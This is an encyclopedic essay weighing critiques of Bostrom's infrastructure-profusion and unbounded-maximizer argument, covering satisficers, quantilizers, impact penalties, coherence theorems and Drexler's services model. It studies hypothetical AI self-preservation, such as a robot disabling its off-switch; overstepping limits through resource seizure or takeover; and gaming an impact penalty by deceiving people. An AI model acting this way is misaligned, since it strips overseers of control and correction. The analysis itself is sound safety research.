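# Critiques of infrastructure profusion and the unbounded maximizer assumption

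## Infrastructure profusion and what it assumes

Infrastructure profusion is a hypothetical failure in which a very capable AI converts most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He contends that even an AI whose only goal is benign and modest, such as making a batch of paperclips or answering one mathematical question, could have reason to take the planet apart. His critics, chiefly the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, the engineer Eric Drexler and the researcher Ben Garfinkel, reply that the argument depends on a peculiar sort of agent, one that keeps spending resources for as long as doing so helps its goal at all. They add that advanced AI may not be like that.

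Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that manages a factory with the final goal of making as many paperclips as it can. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips. In another example, which he traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It rebuilds the solar system as computing hardware, using even the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. The conjecture was open when Bostrom wrote. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved it with the company's model Claude.

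The Riemann case isolates infrastructure profusion better than the paperclip case does. The designers wanted a proof, and a proof hurts nobody, so all of the harm comes from the hardware. In the paperclip case, some of the harm could come from the number of paperclips, which Bostrom counts as a different failure.

Instrumental convergence partly explains why either AI would want so much matter. This is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that such means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The thesis implies that an agent has a reason to want resources, but not how much would be enough. For a goal like "as many paperclips as possible", clearly no amount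 is enough, but the answer is less obvious for a goal like "a million paperclips".

Bostrom argues that the modest goal fares no better. A sensible reasoner, he writes in a passage quoted in philosopher John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. The AI's sensors may be faulty, or it may have miscounted or have false memories of the whole production run. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, it should make more to be safe. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, so it recounts the paperclips, inspects each one repeatedly, and builds ever larger computers to search for mistakes.

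### Bounded utility and bounded effort

The reasoning depends on expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers over everything the action might lead to, weighted by probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this as the standard account of a rational agent in economics and computer science, and adds that real systems can only approximate it.

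Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It has run the factory and is 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, so halting has an expected utility of 0.99999. If recounting the paperclips and replacing any missing ones would make it 99.9999% sure, doing so would raise expected utility by 0.000009. (The replacing matters because counting alone adds no paperclips.) The gain is tiny but positive, so the AI recounts. If another recount would again cut the doubt tenfold, the gain is 0.0000009, and the AI recounts again. Once recounting can no longer reduce the doubt, building a bigger computer might.

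Now charge the AI 0.00001 in utility for each recount.

| Choice | Chance of success | Charge | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.99999 | none | 0.99999 |
| Recount for free | 0.999999 | none | 0.999999 |
| Recount at a charge | 0.999999 | 0.00001 | 0.999989 |

Recounting is now worse than halting, so the AI stops. A much smaller penalty would also stop it. At one billionth per recount, the AI would recount four times and then quit, because a fifth would gain only nine-tenths of a billionth. The total gain from all possible recounts cannot exceed the AI's initial doubt.

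The "unbounded" in "unbounded maximizer" describes the agent's effort, though readers often take it to mean that the agent's utility has no ceiling. The paperclip AI's utility has a ceiling of 1, but its effort has no limit. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point in a talk at Google, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, using the example of an enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, which looks like a small, finite job. But if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and still has spare resources, it will use them to raise that probability.

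Conversely, an AI that earns one point per paperclip, without limit, but loses two points for each paperclip after the millionth, stops at a million. The AI in the last row of the table does nothing, but it is still an expected utility maximizer, because doing nothing maximizes its expected utility. So maximizing expected utility does not by itself produce infrastructure profusion. The agent must also lose no utility from further effort, or so little that any improvement outweighs the loss.

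A person has to give up other things to keep working. A factory manager who recounts paperclips all night loses sleep, pays for the lighting and neglects other work. Bostrom's AI values nothing except its paperclips, so it has no better use for matter and energy. He also expects resources to become easier to obtain as technology matures, until expansion is worthwhile even for steeply diminishing returns. In a 2014 discussion of the chapter, one reader objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stopped optimizing. The objection is fair only if the machine depends on someone else to pay for its electricity.

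### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The AI is an agent, which chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Drexler doubts that general intelligence has to take this form, and expects bounded services to do much of the work.
2. It cares about outcomes, meaning what the world ends up like. Shah objects that coherent choices do not imply a goal of this sort.
3. It maximizes without a cost or stopping rule that would end the effort.
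4. It has the power to act on this. Bostrom assumes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop the AI.

The recounting example challenges the third premise. Bostrom openly limits that premise, making an exception for an AI with a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalizes very wide-ranging effects on the world. He also says the failure may be avoidable, but claims that people convince themselves they have a fix much more easily than they find one. The question, then, is how good the available fixes are.

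### Settling for good enough

The obvious fix is to replace the maximizer with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that meets a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon described the idea in the 1950s. Bostrom considers two ways to build a satisficer.

A designer could build a tolerance into the goal by asking for between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. This changes very little, because the AI can never be certain that the number is in that range, so it has the same reason as before to keep checking.

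Alternatively, the designer could build the tolerance into how the AI chooses, by having it adopt the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. This does remove the pressure towards certainty. Bostrom replies that the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the AI will find first. Building a single factory would qualify, but so would using a galaxy to make success as probable as possible, and if the AI happens to think of that plan first, it has no reason to look further.

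This reply shows that a satisficer *could* adopt an expansive plan, but gives no reason to think that it would. Which plan it adopts depends on the order of its search. A planner that starts with small, ordinary plans will reach one involving a factory long before it reaches one involving the galaxy. Danaher, writing for IEET, was unsure what to make of Bostrom's answer, because it is hard to say how seriously to take remote possibilities when the agent is vastly more capable than any we know. Still, Bostrom is right that a threshold alone does not make a plan modest.

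Later designs try to add the missing limit on optimization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human worker might take, ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top few percent. Suppose one in a million of the base actions is disastrous. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% makes any action at most a hundred times more likely than it was in the base distribution, so the chance of a disastrous action is at most one in ten thousand per draw. A maximizer would pick a disastrous action every time if it scored highest. The quantilizer's protection depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it weakens as the agent makes more choices.

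*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a different design, in which the agent aims for an expected value inside a target range. Unlike Bostrom's AI with a target range of paperclips, this agent has no reason to seek greater certainty. If it expects a million paperclips on average, it has already met the target, even if it thinks there is a fair chance of a shortfall. It then uses separate criteria, including safety, to choose among the plans that meet the target. This directly addresses the worry about which plan the satisficer picks, provided that somebody can write the safety criteria.

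Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses satisficers and quantilizers and expects neither to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance, because they limit the agent's planning on harmless tasks as much as on dangerous ones. This objection is about their usefulness and doesn't support the idea that an advanced AI has to be an unbounded maximizer, though it suggests why a company might drift towards building something closer to one.

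### Short horizons, caution and cheap goals

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, listed three more ways to avoid infrastructure profusion: short time horizons, risk aversion, and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Some of these help much more than others.

Building infrastructure takes effort now and brings benefits later, so an AI that cares only about the state of the factory at six o'clock this evening has no use for a computer that takes a century to build. A hard deadline like this limits expansion better than simply caring less about the future. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future gains exponentially and finds that it would keep expanding, because discounting reduces the present value of the resources used for a future space probe by the same factor as the present value of what the probe collects. Even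 with a deadline, a powerful AI could do a lot of damage before six, and one that reasons like the AI Bostrom describes might be unsure whether its clock is right.

Short horizons are a practical problem because people want AI for long projects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that naively shortening the horizon would produce agents that can't plan for the long term. It also cites work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) that combines short-sighted optimization with approval feedback. In their experiments, this combination could keep language-model agents from gaming their objective over several steps. So training with a short horizon need not make a system useless.

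Risk aversion is the best developed of the three. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra resource less than the last, ideally with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. If such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails, rebellion has an expected utility of at most 0.5, because utility cannot exceed 1. If the AI also believes there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, so the AI would prefer that payment to a 50% chance of taking over the universe.

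A ceiling on utility makes a difference here, unlike in the paperclip case, because rebellion can end in ruin and a recount can't. The AI in Forethought's example still prefers more wealth to less, and would take extra resources if it could do so without risking or giving up anything. The protection also disappears if the AI is surer of victory than of being paid, since no sum of money can then make up the gap. Shulman had described the same limit in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*: risk aversion favours accepting a credible offer unless the AI thinks it very likely to win a conflict, and a powerful enough system could simply seize what it wanted. Risk aversion thus weakens the argument mainly through the fourth premise, by restraining an AI that might lose.

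Giving an AI a goal that is easy to achieve does the least, on its own, to prevent infrastructure profusion. The AI in Bostrom's example makes its million paperclips early, then keeps working to reduce its slight remaining doubt that it has succeeded. An easy goal leaves the AI little to gain from further work, but it will still pursue that small gain unless it also places some negative value on effort.

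### Getting the cost right

The penalty itself is still hard to specify. Adding it to the paperclip calculation took one line, but recounts are easy to penalize. An AI penalized only for recounts will build a telescope to look at the paperclips, or a second AI to count them. The penalty has to cover everything the designers would object to, including things they haven't thought of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked through some attempts to limit an AI's impact in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Suppose the AI scores 1 for a full cauldron, minus a penalty for its impact on the world. One might measure impact by counting how many things in the AI's model of the world an action disturbs. This works until the AI learns about gravity and its model shows that every particle it moves affects every other particle within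 reach, even if very slightly. Every action then incurs the same penalty, so the penalty no longer discourages any particular action.

A better measure adds up the differences between the world after an action and the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Yudkowsky sees three problems with it. An AI that cures cancer would have reason to make sure the patients die anyway, so that the death statistics stay the same. Chaotic systems such as the weather will diverge whatever the AI does, so it would have little reason not to rearrange the atmosphere to suit its goals. The AI could also try to make the world look as though it had done nothing, including by deceiving people.

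These are good objections to particular formulas, because the AI searches so hard for whatever a formula fails to forbid. They do not show that every workable penalty term has such a gap. To stop a recount, the term only has to penalize large interventions, which is easier than capturing everything people value. But a crude limit, say on energy use, gives the AI a reason to have others use the energy on its behalf, and the more capable the AI, the less one would want to rely on having closed every such loophole.

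A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought the problem was overblown and suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter saw no reason to suppose that an AI that can't understand the second half of this instruction would understand the first. Bostrom's answer, which he gives for a different example, is that a superintelligent AI may know perfectly well what its designers meant and still act on the goal they actually gave it. The commenter's reply works if designers can give an AI its goals through its understanding of language, so that the tacit limits come with the request, whereas Bostrom's works if the goal is a separate formula that the AI uses its understanding to pursue.

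## Whether coherent choice implies having goals

Infrastructure profusion requires an AI that cares what the world ends up like. Coherence arguments are one reason to expect this of advanced AI. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices break the axioms of expected utility theory will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales traces the use of these arguments in predicting AI behaviour to the researcher Steve Omohundro and to Yudkowsky.

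Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple, pays a penny for a banana, another for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It is now three pennies poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

The agent's preferences break transitivity, one of the four axioms in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

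- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in place of A.

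By the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it always maximizes the expected value of some utility function. People who worry about AI argue that a very capable AI would satisfy the axioms, because it would not lose money by trading in a circle back to what it started with. They conclude that it would be an expected utility maximizer, and they add that expected utility maximizers seek resources and resist being switched off.

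### Capable agents that break the axioms

The part of the argument about losing money comes from the money pumps, not from the theorem itself. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a money pump for every axiom.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose 2023 critique Bales discusses, denies that there is a good money-pump argument for completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and an extra £100 on the lawyer's salary may not settle it. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent person would be swayed by the £100. Such a person might swap the better-paid law job for the music job, then swap the music job for the law job without the £100. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet the person ends up worse off. Thornley proposes that an agent should never take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks the second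 swap, and he argues that an agent that can see which trades are coming will never have to act against its preferences to follow it. An agent with gaps of this kind can therefore avoid the money pump, even though it cannot be an expected utility maximizer, since utilities would put law and music on a single scale.

Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. He thinks the weak point is continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. This may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

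He also doubts that a capable AI would bother to make itself unexploitable. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Boards survive this because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit the cycles. It is easier to take advantage of a company or an AI by lying to it or threatening it, and perfectly coherent preferences don't protect against that. Exact expected utility maximization over a detailed model of the world is also computationally intractable. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI closer to expected utility maximization, though perhaps not very close, and mostly in the situations it is likely to meet.

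That weakens the argument, but it isn't a strong objection. If expected utility maximizers are dangerous, a good approximation to one is probably dangerous too.

### The robot that only twitches

Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that even if a superintelligent AI looks perfectly coherent to us, we cannot infer from this whether it has goals.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every possible situation. Here the situation includes the whole history, meaning the sequence of states and actions so far. Take any policy at all and define a utility function like this:

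U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximizes U. Since this works for every policy, we can't predict anything about what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches, which could be a random number generator wired to some motors. Over ten steps it twitches ten times and scores 10 out of 10 on its own U, while a robot that stopped at step four to seize a power station would score at most 9. The twitching robot is therefore an expected utility maximizer, but it doesn't try to seize power stations. It also doesn't have the goal of twitching as much as possible, since a robot with that goal would have reason to guard its batteries and stop people from unplugging it. If the random robot breaks down, its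 utility function is one on which breaking down at that moment was best.

A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that the formula needs one repair. Suppose someone is going to switch the robot off after step ten. If the robot spent step four disabling the switch, it would lose one point but gain one for every twitch after step ten, so a maximizer of the total would do it. The fix is to award nothing from the first departure onwards. Shah accepted the correction and said he had been assuming that the robot runs forever. The problem is a small technical one, but it shows how easily a harmless-looking score, added up over time, gives an agent a reason to survive.

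Shah thinks a robot this useless could in principle be intelligent, since it might contain a part that predicts the future very well but has no influence on the motors. He agrees that nobody would build it, but points out that this is a fact about people rather than a consequence of rationality.

### States and histories

The construction works because U can depend on the whole history. The fruit trader's choices can be explained in the same way. Perhaps it values a banana more than an apple at noon, a carrot more than a banana at one o'clock, and an apple more than a carrot at two. Or perhaps it likes the round trip. People often pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home without being exploited.

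Now suppose that utility depends only on the final state of the world and that more money is better. The trader ends with the same apple and threepence less, so no such utility function can make the trip worthwhile. Under these assumptions, the axioms rule out some behavior.

However, the theorem works for whatever one chooses to call an outcome, and it gives no reason to choose states. The AI in the paperclip calculation cared only whether a million paperclips existed, so its utility function was over states, but this was an assumption. An AI with a utility function that rewards twitches could be just as coherent.

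States also leave out much that people care about. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives the example of wanting to write a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to settle whether the writer has succeeded, because the records may be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Many moral rules also depend on the past, since someone who keeps promises cares about what they promised earlier as well as how things turn out.

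Ngo adds that even preferences over states rule out less behaviour than they seem to. The trader never returns to exactly the same state, because it is older and remembers the trades. Dismissing those differences as irrelevant means deciding which features of the world matter, and the argument then depends on a judgement about which goals are plausible. He has since lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence he used, though he stands by the post's overall argument.

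Shah later made the same point with the example of a deterministic world in which an AI can foresee everything. The AI would presumably be no less dangerous there than in our world. But it would never face a gamble, so most of the axioms would not apply, and the rest would require little more than that its preferences not be circular. It would be strange if that were enough to show that the AI will take over the world.

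### How much Shah concedes

Shah argues only against the claim that an agent's intelligence alone lets us infer that it is goal-directed, meaning that it acts, across varied situations, to bring about certain outcomes. He does not argue against the separate claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents. He also expects that an AI with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because simple functions tend to describe goals, and a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, unlike the twitching robot's, which would be an enormous table if written out in full.

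When he wrote the post, he doubted that scaling up deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, would produce general intelligence. In later discussion he said he thought this more likely than he had before, and so also thought it more likely that powerful AI will be goal-directed. He still rejects the idea that mathematics settles whether it will be.

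One reviewer objected that Yudkowsky never claimed that coherent choice implies having goals. On this reading, he claimed only that *if* an agent has goals, it had better pursue them by maximizing expected utility. Shah replied that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not anyone intended it. That seems a fair reason to have written the post, though it makes the post more a correction to an argument than a case for expecting safe AI.

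### Modelling an agent as a maximizer

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) accepts Shah's logic but thinks it leaves out a connection. Anything can be modelled as an expected utility maximizer, but the interesting cases are those where this is the *best* way to model it.

It is usually easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand. But a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot just as well as one that simulates the world and picks the action with the highest U, and it is far shorter. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it treats it as a maximizer, and expects most such systems to seek things like computing power and survival.

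Shah answered that this "proves too much". Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, but that gives them no reason to fear a takeover. This example is a good objection to a definition based on what a particular observer finds convenient, but a weaker one to the definition based on program length, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers. Another commenter raised what seems to be a bigger problem, which is that one must already know a lot about how a proposed AI will behave to tell whether it is best modelled as a maximizer. Anyone who knows that much can ask directly whether the AI will be dangerous.

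Shah saw no conflict between Fernandez's argument and his own post. He wanted people to base their arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, and Fernandez had done so.

### A pressure on agents that already care

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence matters if it makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules none out. She adds that an agent may be incoherent given what it actually wants, although other preferences could make the same actions coherent.

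Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant just wants the user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two inconsistently from one deal to the next, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is true even though one could invent a utility function that makes the sequence ideal. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival assistant without the fault may replace it.

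Grace thinks a reformed agent will usually resemble the old one, with less internal conflict. If it used to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. Because it no longer works against itself, it will also get more of what it already wanted, which makes it more goal-directed in Shah's sense.

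She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. An agent without anything like preferences might not face the pressure at all.

Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He agreed that an agent that cares about fairly simple things has reason to become more coherent. Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, where an agent has some drive towards something at least some of the time, and strongly having them, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence helps to explain the move from weak to strong. Shah accepted this, though he shared her uncertainty about the size of the effect. He thought the gap was in the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. For instance, he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

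Part of the confusion was over the word "imply", which Shah's title originally used, as the title of Fernandez's post still shows. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, pointed out that "imply" can mean "make likely" in ordinary speech and suggested "entail", which the title now uses. Grace then wrote a summary that Shah approved, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). According to the summary, coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI must be goal-directed, but they do suggest that systems that are already slightly goal-directed face some pressure to become more so.

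Ngo was less satisfied. In a comment on Grace's essay, he compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. Health points bear some relation to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, such as that having more is always better. But it would still be unclear what it means for a person to have forty health points. He thinks nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer either. Grace's answer to Shah relies on preferences inside the agent, but she explains a preference as a tendency to favour certain outcomes, which is a description of behaviour.

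Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a sound theory of health points would be wonderful for doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about triage, but would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. The comparison suggests that Grace's argument gives some reason to expect less waste from an agent that visibly wants things. The argument is much less help in working out what is going on inside a neural network, or whether anything in there counts as wanting.

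### Training that grades outcomes

The argument resumed in 2026, when a commenter on Shah's post complained that the objection overlooked how real agents come about. In almost any reinforcement learning environment, reward depends on what happens later, so a system that runs in circles scores worse and training weeds it out. Evolution does much the same to animals. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference.

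Someone else replied that this supplies a premise Shah had said was missing. The case for danger has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for whatever reason, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. Training on outcomes could well be the reason, and AI companies already train their models this way. The respondent expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But there is no proof that they must, and the respondent considers the possibility that they won't important for anyone trying to make AI safe.

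The reply is logically correct, but nobody is going to train a twitching robot, so the complaint is right about what deserves attention. An argument based on training, however, depends on what the training rewards. Grading removes preferences that lead to bad grades. A preference for keeping promises is also a preference over histories, and if promise-keepers score as well as everyone else, there is no reason for grading on results to remove it.

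A blog post from May 2026 builds on this possibility with the example of an AI trader that cares only about profit and a copy whose utility depends on its actions. The copy scores 1 for making the same trade whenever the original would trade legally, and 1 for not trading whenever the original would break the law. This is Shah's formula with a restriction added. The copy maximizes expected utility, matches the original on every legal trade, and has no reason to want the profits of an illegal one.

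The author acknowledges several drawbacks. Actions are harder to grade than results, because profits come in daily while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Training an original and then a copy might double the cost. As AI becomes more capable, it also gets harder to tell whether it is obeying a rule such as "don't deceive us" or has only learned to appear to. The method also requires building the profit-maximizer first, which is a bad plan if it is superintelligent. The author hopes to use the method while AI is still at roughly human level.

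## Whether advanced AI would be a single agent

Bostrom's argument starts with an agent, and coherence arguments are about how an agent chooses. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether general intelligence would take the form of an agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general intelligence is a growing set of services that perform tasks, and agents are one optional product.

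### From automated research to services

Drexler starts from how researchers improve AI. They pick a problem, define a range of possible designs, search it and test what they find. The parts of this work that still need people are human tasks like any other, so if better AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate these too. In 2019 programs already searched for better neural network designs and training algorithms, but people still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time.

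As AI takes over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up the next. This could lead to an intelligence explosion without any system having to rewrite itself. Development systems build other systems, which people can test before releasing them as stable products. A product such as a translation system doesn't need to be able to build AI itself.

Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* defines a service as an AI system that produces a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and time. No single service can do everything, but when a new task comes up, some services can build a new one for it by training a system or combining existing ones. The collection as a whole can therefore take on any task.

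Drexler's main example is language translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but that knowledge gives it no reason to do anything beyond taking in a text and producing a translation.

### One project, several services

Suppose the project is to cure cancer. An unbounded maximizer with this goal would keep adding computers and laboratories to reduce the risk that some patient relapses, much as the paperclip AI kept recounting. Drexler would have people divide the work among services, with help from AI. Part of the project might look like this, with invented figures:

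| Task | Computing budget | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the literature for proteins to target | 100 processor-hours | Monday | Ranked list of proteins |
| Design molecules that bind to one protein | 1,000 processor-hours | Friday | Ten molecules |
| Predict the molecules' side effects | 200 processor-hours | The next Tuesday | Risk estimate for each |
| Draft a clinical trial | 50 processor-hours | End of the month | Plan for doctors to approve |

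Suppose the design service estimates a 98% chance that at least one of its ten molecules will bind. Like the factory AI whose goal concerned only six o'clock, the service has no use for a new data centre, because the centre wouldn't be ready by Friday. The service delivers its molecules with an estimate of the remaining uncertainty, and people decide whether to pay for another round.

Drexler adds that strong optimization can make such a service narrower. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers left out whatever didn't add speed. If developers penalize the design service for computation and side effects during training, an ability to plan the construction of data centres increases the penalty without improving the designs, so training tends to remove it.

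Much of the protection here comes from the deadline. In a discussion of the model, Ngo asked Shah whether a service would seize extra resources if they helped with its bounded task. Shah said it would, but that the hope is no service can seize and use very much before its time runs out. That seems reasonable for a service that designs molecules for a week, but less so for one that runs for a year.

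### Agents that satisfy the axioms trivially

Drexler also argues that little can be predicted about a system's behavior from the fact that it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent violates them only if it makes choices that no utility function could fit. An agent that never acts makes no choices, one that values all outcomes equally can't choose inconsistently, and neither can one that acts only once. A translation system that treats each text as a separate job is much like the agent that acts once.

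Shah's twitching robot supports a similar conclusion, but his construction lets utility depend on the whole history, and a critic can refuse to count such utility functions. That objection doesn't apply to Drexler's examples, which fit utility functions over states of the world. But they cover far fewer systems, and an agent that acts only once could still do something terrible.

Drexler then argues that a group of rational agents need not behave like one agent. There is no standard way to combine their utilities, and the company board whose majority votes formed a cycle had no consistent ranking as a group. AI services can also have opposing jobs, so one might propose clinical trials while another looks for flaws in them, and a hospital could consult either.

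### Competition from agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AI tools, which only supply information, will lose out to agents, which act. One reason is speed. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed. When grandmasters first teamed up with chess programs, they chose most moves themselves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people still helped a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks.

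Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from and how long to think. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as any tool.

Drexler accepts that speed matters for tactical decisions, but thinks quality matters more for strategy. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and he expects senior people to keep the final choice. His model also allows AI to act, since he counts the planning and steering systems of a self-driving car as services. Gwern gives good reasons to expect companies to want AI that acts, but a trading system can act in microseconds without needing to gather resources after the market closes.

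*Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem. If someone asks a planning tool for the best way to use the resources they control, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge.

### One general model or many modules

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that separate services could keep up with a unified system. He notes that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, and argues that if many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build them into one system that picks up new tasks quickly. He also argues that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into anything competitive. Shah expected services to come first, but he also thought a single system trained end to end would do better at most tasks once there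 was enough data and computing power.

Drexler replied, in emails that Shah posted, that unified agents look simpler only because people treat them as black boxes. Whatever combines the skills inside an agent could presumably combine services too. He also expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, so merging them would gain little.

Large language models have mostly proved Ngo and Shah right about this, since a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialized systems for specialized services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which automating a hundred tasks separately costs $1 trillion each, or $100 trillion in total. Building one general model for $999 billion and adapting it to each task for another $1 billion would cost about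 $1.1 trillion.

Only a few firms can afford to train the best general models, and a flaw in one of them may carry over to every service built on it. This weakens one of Drexler's safeguards, because a service that checks clinical trials is less useful if it shares the flaws of the service that designed them. But a model with general abilities need not have a single overarching goal. Drexler observed in 2023 that developers adapt general models to particular roles through further training and instructions, and he thought generality made this easier. Although his picture of separate modules was mostly wrong, general models can still be given bounded tasks.

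### Dividing the work and joining it up again

Some tasks may be hard to divide among separate services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it. He couldn't see how CAIS would split this between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to debates about AI safety, asked how a service could judge how disruptive a new technology would be. There is too little past data to train a narrow system for this. A general reasoner might be able to do it, but could also replace many of the narrow services.

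Drexler answers that organizations already divide knowledge and labour to do things no individual could, and that AI systems trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide the work internally. This shows that complex work has parts, but Ngo's objection is that people may not understand those parts. He says that if the parts didn't need recognizable jobs, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

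The separate services also need to be coordinated, and Ngo worries about an overseer service that assigns work to the others. It would need broad knowledge and might have to follow a plan for a very long time, and if it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. He also expects companies to remove people who slow things down, including chief executives who can no longer improve on the AI's advice. The combined system might then get an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

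Drexler also concedes that services could combine into an agent, whether or not anyone intends it. He expects researchers to encounter many smaller failures of this kind first, a view similar to Garfinkel's case for gradual development.

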